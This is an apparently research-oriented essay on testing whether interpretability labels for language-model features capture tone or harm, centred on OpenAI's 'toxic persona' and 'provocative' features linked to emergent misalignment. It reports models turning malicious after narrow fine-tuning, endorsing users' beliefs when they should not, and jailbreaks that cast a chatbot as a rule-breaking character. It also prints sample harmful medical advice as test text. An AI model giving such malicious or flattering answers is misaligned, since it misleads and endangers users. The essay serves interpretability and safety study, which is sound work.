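Suppose this feature is active on 95 percent of texts rated 5 for harshness and 70 percent of texts rated 4, whether or not they are harmful. If 44 of the 50 harsh, harmful texts are rated 5 and the rest 4, the feature will be active on about 92 percent of them (0.88 × 95 + 0.12 × 70). If 20 of the 50 harsh, harmless texts are rated 5 and the rest 4, it will be active on 80 percent of those (0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 70). The apparent effect of harm disappears when the tester compares texts with the same rating.

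A feature may also respond to two unrelated things, such as sarcasm and instructions for handling poison. It might then be active on half of the harsh, harmless texts, and nearly all of that half might be sarcastic. The 50 percent share alone would look like a weak response to harshness in general. The tester can check for this by dividing each cell by type, such as sarcasm, swearing and impatience. With ten texts of each type, the standard error of each share can be as high as 0.16, so only large differences will be clear.

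These types can differ in how strongly they are associated with harm. Herrmann and colleagues found that 91 percent of the memes with personal attacks were labeled "hateful" in the original dataset, compared with 60 percent of those with vulgar language. If all the harsh, harmful texts contain personal attacks and all the harsh, harmless ones contain swearing, a feature for personal attacks will look like a feature for harm.

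### Careful labels that score badly

A scorer can also have trouble with the label itself. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B from three sources: the Delphi pipeline, a labelling agent and human interpretability experts. The agent could write test sentences, measure the feature's activation on them, and amplify the feature to see how Gemma's output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the automated labels and did the scoring.

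| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares a detection score for the experts (58 percent) with average scores for the agent (82 percent) and Delphi (84 percent). The experts were behind by 14 to 16 points in average score and by 23 to 27 points in detection.

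The experts had tried to write labels that covered edge cases and set clear limits, but the scorer seems to have applied them poorly. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and explained which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59 percent. A careful reader would accept every passage containing "so far" under either label, and the other two phrases are rare in ordinary text, so the scorer probably misapplied the longer label.

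The embedding scores support the same conclusion. They compare numerical representations of the label and each passage, without asking a language model to apply the label, and they are nearly equal for all three sources. This support is limited because Paulo and colleagues found that embedding scores agree only weakly with human judgement.

Another explanation, which Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest but call weakly supported, is that many features may have no accurate one-sentence description, so no label can score very well. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6 percent for the five features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, and 76.7 percent for the five whose activity was most scattered. People insult and threaten each other in many different words, so a tone or harm feature may well belong to the scattered group. A score of 0.77 might then be close to the best any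 label could achieve.

A tester can check whether wording is the problem by writing several versions of the tone and harm labels in advance, some short and some detailed, and scoring them all on the same texts. If scores vary as much between versions of one label as between the two labels, the result is weak evidence about the feature. The tester should report the scores for every version, not just the best one. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once made 45 attempts to reword a label for a gain of 2 percent. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

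Bad labels can also score high. When Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's labels for 50 features, they judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The other seven described the text before the active token, although the feature was better explained by the words it made the model more likely to write next.

A feature of this last kind might make an insult more likely as the next word. It would be active just before insults, which occur mostly in harsh text, so the label "hostile tone" might score well. The tester can check by amplifying the feature while the model writes about something neutral, such as cooking. If insults appear, the label should mention that effect.

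Testing only the strongest activations can also mislead. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker activations, which make up over 98 percent of the total, look different and much noisier. A tester should therefore have people rate the tone and harm of some weakly activating passages from ordinary text. If most are neither harsh nor harmful, the winning label describes only the feature's strongest responses.

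### When tone is part of the harm

In threats and harassment, a hostile tone often causes some of the harm. The same abuse in a neutral tone may frighten or humiliate someone much less. Critics of the four-cell design could therefore argue that tone and harm are not separate properties, and that any text that seems to separate them is unusual or artificial.

The memes that Herrmann and colleagues labelled show how closely the two can go together.

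| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

The correlation between incivility and intolerance is about 0.61, yet about 120 memes (6 percent of the collection) are intolerant but civil, and about 260 (13 percent) are uncivil but tolerant. The same numbers of texts would easily fill two cells of 50. These shares may not hold elsewhere, because the memes come from a dataset designed to be difficult. Intolerance is also broader than harm in the sense used here.

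People can also learn to judge tone and content separately, although it takes practice. The two expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 for tone and 0.78 for content. Agreement between the experts and a trained non-expert was much lower, between 0.37 and 0.42.

The test needs only enough examples in which harm and its usual tone occur separately, even if some kinds of harm always carry that tone. With a perfect scorer, about 42 distractors are enough to detect a 70 to 30 split between the labels. Theft, fraud and poisoning provide many examples, because people can plan them calmly. Some threats are calm too, such as the remark that it would be a shame if someone's brakes failed.

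Results for fraud may not apply to harassment. A feature for verbal abuse would be active only on texts that are both harsh and harmful, so it would be inactive on polite phishing emails and savage film reviews. The labels "hostile tone" and "intent to harm" would therefore each be incomplete.

To find out where tone can be separated from harm, the tester can have people rate the harm of each text before and after a neutral rewrite, then compare the results by type of harm. Suppose 45 of 50 requests for help with fraud are still rated harmful after the rewrite, but only 6 of 50 harassing messages are. The tester can then compare the labels on fraud, but should report that the set cannot separate tone from harm in harassment.

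## What the test would ask of OpenAI's "toxic persona" and "provocative" features

Fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, sometimes makes it start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for features that control emergent misalignment. They found ten, and most of the labels they chose describe a tone or a genre. Later work at OpenAI added a feature named "provocative". A four-cell set could show whether such labels fit the texts that activate the features, but testing how the features affect the model's answers takes a different kind of experiment.

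### How OpenAI found and labelled the ten features

OpenAI's researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They gave the model 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and compared its activations before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most in models fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice.

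They then steered GPT-4o with each of these features, which means adding the feature's decoder direction d to the activations h at every token:

h′ = h + α·d

α sets the steering strength. The researchers tried all 1,000 features at one strength, then tested the 40 that caused the most misalignment at 15 strengths each. For each feature, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. The table shows the ten features with the strongest effects. Without steering, GPT-4o scored 0 percent.

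| Label | Activating texts, as the researchers describe them | Misalignment when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice | 43% |
| Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | 23% |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense | 15% |
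| Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about pop culture | 9% |
| Misc. fiction/narration | Mixed genres | 8% |
| Understatement | Fiction that plays down events | 7% |
| Scathing review | Snarky negative reviews | 6% |
| First person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | 6% |

A sarcastic tone alone did not count as misalignment. The grading model checked answers for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and put merely satirical or absurd answers in a separate category.

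The researchers labelled each feature by examining the web pages and chats that activated it most strongly, combining their own reading with automated labels from OpenAI's o3 model. They also used the logit lens, which lists the words that a feature's direction most strongly promotes as the model's next output. For "scathing review", these include "pathetic", "dreadful" and "lousy".

Wang and colleagues give no detection, fuzzing or simulation scores for any of the ten labels. The labels also describe only the strongest activations, so they may fit weaker ones less well.

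### Evidence for the "toxic persona" label

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the "toxic persona" label in an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules. They collected 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary prompts, then used a language model to identify the jailbreaks that told the chatbot to play a rule-breaking character. The feature's peak activation distinguished these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with one of 0.93.

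The comparison with other jailbreaks is more useful here. Those prompts can also seek harmful answers, for example under the pretext of historical research, yet they usually activated the feature less, so a harmful purpose alone doesn't explain the strongest activations. But prompts that describe a rule-breaking character may also be harsher in tone, so the result doesn't separate "hostile tone" from "toxic persona".

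The comparison also reverses detection by using the activation to predict whether a prompt fits the label. A feature could pass while also being active on many texts that don't fit. In web text, the "toxic persona" feature is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, where nobody is giving a chatbot instructions.

Besides tone and harm, the "toxic persona" label involves a third property, a character with consistent traits. A tester could check for this by writing every text in the four-cell set twice, once as a character's speech and once as an ordinary statement. With 50 texts for each of the eight resulting kinds, the set would have 400 texts.

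The tester also has to decide whether to judge harm by the writer's intentions or the character's. When a novelist quotes a murderer, the passage is harsh either way, but it is harmful only by the murderer's intentions, since the novelist doesn't intend to injure anyone. Raters should record the two judgments separately, because many of the feature's strongest examples may be passages like this.

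Detection suits this feature better than fuzzing does. Wang and colleagues note that its highest activations often fall on words that reveal little about the toxic content. Many of the ten features seem to respond to properties shared across long stretches of text, so marking a single insult could miss those properties.

### Obvious and subtle bad advice

The training data for these experiments already includes examples for the neutral, harmful cell. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin before each sauna visit to thin the blood, and plays down the need for a doctor. It sounds like ordinary medical advice, but thinner blood could make the bleeding worse.

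Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to raise the "sarcasm/satire" and "sarcasm in fiction" features, while subtly wrong advice raised "understatement". In the four subjects that Wang and colleagues compare in detail, models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers, at 4 to 14 percent compared with 0 to 3 percent for subtly wrong advice. Yet subtly wrong advice led to at least as much misalignment, with scores of 60 to 71 percent compared with 56 to 62 percent for obviously wrong advice.

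The researchers measured the increase on the 44 test questions, in models that training had already changed, so these results don't show that the understatement feature is active on subtly wrong advice. To test the label, someone would have to run the advice itself through the original GPT-4o and record the activations.

The correct answers can fill the neutral, harmless cell. The obviously wrong answers can't supply the harsh texts, because the published examples are as calm as the others, however absurd their content. A tester would have to write harsh versions, such as these:

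- **Harsh and harmful:** "Stop whining about your nose. Take an aspirin before every sauna and don't waste a doctor's time."
- **Harsh and harmless:** "Stop whining about your nose. Drink some water, use a saline spray and go and see a doctor."

Wrong advice is not always harmful, so raters still have to check each answer. One subtly wrong answer about mathematics says that a method for finding a function's highest or lowest value always finds the best solution overall. This error is unlikely to injure anyone. Such answers are a useful control. If a feature is active on them as often as on the aspirin advice, it may be responding to errors rather than harm.

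Only OpenAI can measure GPT-4o's activations, but outsiders could test similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's search for such features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security again increased the activation of features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas. Amplifying a Gemma 3 27B feature that they consider similar to OpenAI's toxic persona produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning alone.

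### The "provocative" and assistant features

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a different way of finding features. They took good and bad answers that a model had given to the same prompts, then estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

contribution ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

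Here a is the activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The term g is how a small change in the activations would affect the model's loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The contribution is large when the feature's direction is more strongly present than usual and increasing it would make the answer more likely. The researchers averaged the contribution over the prompt and looked for features that contributed much more to the bad answers.

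OpenAI applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and to one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Amplifying it in models without these problems increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than amplifying any other feature tested. The first figure must be in percentage points, because the model had shown no misalignment before.

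Dupre la Tour and Mossing had GPT-5 describe the feature's top activating texts and the steered outputs separately. It described the top texts as long political arguments, including "emotionally charged public commentary". It called the steered outputs "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", often with violent or extreme rhetoric. The feature's name therefore fits the steered outputs better than the top activating texts. The researchers give no scores for how well the name predicts activation.

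The description of the top texts covers both a topic and a tone. To separate them, a tester would add calm political writing, such as a summary of a planning law, and angry writing about something else, such as a complaint about a referee. If the feature is active on the summary but not the complaint, "political argument" is a better label than "provocative".

A companion post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers features that became less active after training on bad advice. GPT-5 labelled the feature with the largest drop "instructional explanatory content". Its activating texts reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's default tone, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Amplifying it reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model.

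GPT-5 described the answers with the assistant feature amplified as "clear, neutral, practical advice", which could also describe the tone of the aspirin answer. The feature might therefore be active on harmful advice, even though amplifying it makes harmful answers rarer.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

Detection, fuzzing and simulation don't test what the model does when a feature is amplified, so a tone label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature even if amplifying that feature causes harm.

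The texts that activate the scathing review feature are mostly snarky reviews, which are harsh but harmless, and amplifying the feature raised overall misalignment by only 6 points. But on a separate test of whether the model ranked CVs incorrectly, amplifying it raised the score from 0 to 77 percent. A reader would have no reason to expect this from the label.

The toxic persona feature can also influence text that doesn't sound toxic. Wang and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o predicted the words of each training set with the feature amplified. The model's predictions improved on every set of wrong advice, including the subtly wrong answers, and got worse on nearly all the correct sets. So even if only hostile speech activates this feature, amplifying it also makes harmful advice in a calm tone more likely.

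Labels give some information about a feature's effects. Vetter and colleagues used them to choose about 30 features per model, favouring labels that mentioned jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or mockery, and about 20 percent of the chosen features caused emergent misalignment when amplified. In three of the models, the chosen features produced an average of 2.2 to 4.6 percent misaligned answers at their best strength. Random features that had also become more active after fine-tuning produced 0.2 percent or less. The researchers did not compare tone labels with harm labels, so the result doesn't show which kind better predicts a feature's effects.

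### Scoring a label on the feature's effects

Paulo and colleagues designed a score for labels that describe what a feature causes. In intervention scoring, the model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The scorer reads each continuation and calculates how probable the label is as a description of what the text contains more of than usual. The score is the average difference in log-probability:

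S = average log p(label | amplified text) − average log p(label | normal text)

If the label's log-probability is −6 after the amplified text and −8 after the normal text, S is 2, which means amplifying the feature made the label about e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. A long or unusual label isn't automatically penalised, because the same label appears in both terms.

Very strong steering can make a model repeat one word, an effect that is easy to describe but not informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions by similar amounts. They found a slight negative correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores, although the two scores used different labels for each feature. One feature made the model write words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6. If a tone label and a harm label both score badly on detection,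 the tester should look at the feature's effects before deciding it has no clear meaning.

Intervention scoring alone doesn't separate tone from harm. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, which would raise the probability of both the "hostile tone" and "intent to harm" labels. Short continuations would also favor the tone label. Paulo and colleagues generated at most eight new tokens, which is enough for an insult but rarely enough for dangerous advice.

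A tester can separate a feature's effect on tone from its effect on harm by generating longer answers with the feature amplified and having people rate them for both. The prompts might ask for a film review and for help with nosebleeds. The effect is mainly on tone if the reviews become savage but the medical advice stays safe, and mainly on harm if the advice becomes dangerous but stays polite.

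### Why one steering strength isn't enough

A feature's effect can change with steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a Qwen3-1.7B feature they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top texts contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about its identity at five steering strengths and collected 96 answers at each.

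| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 (no steering) | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

The label suggests that amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At +500, the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 answers met the researchers' standard for varied wording, compared with 89 without steering. The usual automated check for broken text flagged none of the 96.

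A disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning it down reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as expected from its label, but the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 percent. Nearly 90 percent of these answers met the standard for wording. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent change of this kind, so they don't estimate how common such changes are.

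*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that features can also behave differently across prompts. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), some features related to narrative brought out the model's assistant persona when the researchers steered them negatively. Anyone who names a feature after its steered outputs should therefore test both directions, several strengths and more than one kind of prompt.

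Strong steering may also produce effects that the feature never has in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a Gemma feature that is active on names the model doesn't recognise. Strong steering made the model decline to answer questions, but values from the feature's natural range had hardly any effect. They recommend copying the feature's value from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't, then calculating how much of the difference this reproduces:

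share reproduced = (rate after copying − original rate) / (natural difference between the prompts)

Suppose a jailbreak with a villainous character gets harmful answers 60 percent of the time, and the same request without the character gets them 10 percent of the time. If copying the toxic persona feature's value from the jailbreak into the plain request raises the plain request's rate to 20 percent, the feature's natural value reproduces only (20 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.2 of the difference. The share could be this small even if strong steering with the feature had a large effect.

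### What each result would imply for the labels

The table shows how each activation pattern in a four-cell set would bear on the two names.

| Where the feature is active | "Toxic persona" | "Provocative" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh texts, harmful or not | "Toxic" is right only in the sense of hostile or rude | The name fits as a description of tone |
| Harmful texts, harsh or not | "Toxic" is right only in the sense of harmful | The name is wrong about what activates the feature |
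| Only texts that are both | The label should mention both hostility and harm | The label should add that the text is harmful |
| Texts that are either | "Toxic" fits in its broadest sense | The label should add calm, harmful text |
| No difference between the cells | The character may matter more than tone or harm | The political topic may matter more than tone or harm |

Any of the first four patterns would still leave the word "persona" in "toxic persona" untested. That word is justified only if the feature is more active when a character is speaking than when the same content appears as an ordinary statement.

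The "scathing review" label predicts that the feature will be active on savage but harmless reviews. If the feature is also active on equally savage complaints and emails, "harsh criticism" would be a better label, because the genre doesn't matter. If it is active only on reviews, the label should still mention reviews.

Understatement needs its own test texts because it is neither harsh nor quite neutral. A tester could compare remarks that play down a danger, such as "It's only a small gas leak", with remarks that play down something trivial, such as "It's only a small coffee stain". If the feature activates on both, that would support the existing label, but if it activates only on the remarks about danger, that would suggest it responds to playing down danger.

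The test would compare whether the assistant feature activates on the aspirin answer and on the correct answer to the same question. If it activates on both, the label "instructional explanatory content" correctly omits safety. If it activates only on the correct answer, the label is too broad.

None of these outcomes would change the steering results, but they could change how developers use the features. Wang and colleagues suggest using the toxic persona feature as an early warning, because its activation rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which their main test found no misalignment. If the feature responds to harsh tone, training a model on harmless insult comedy might trigger the same warning. OpenAI could check this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on harsh but harmless text and measuring both the feature and the misalignment score.
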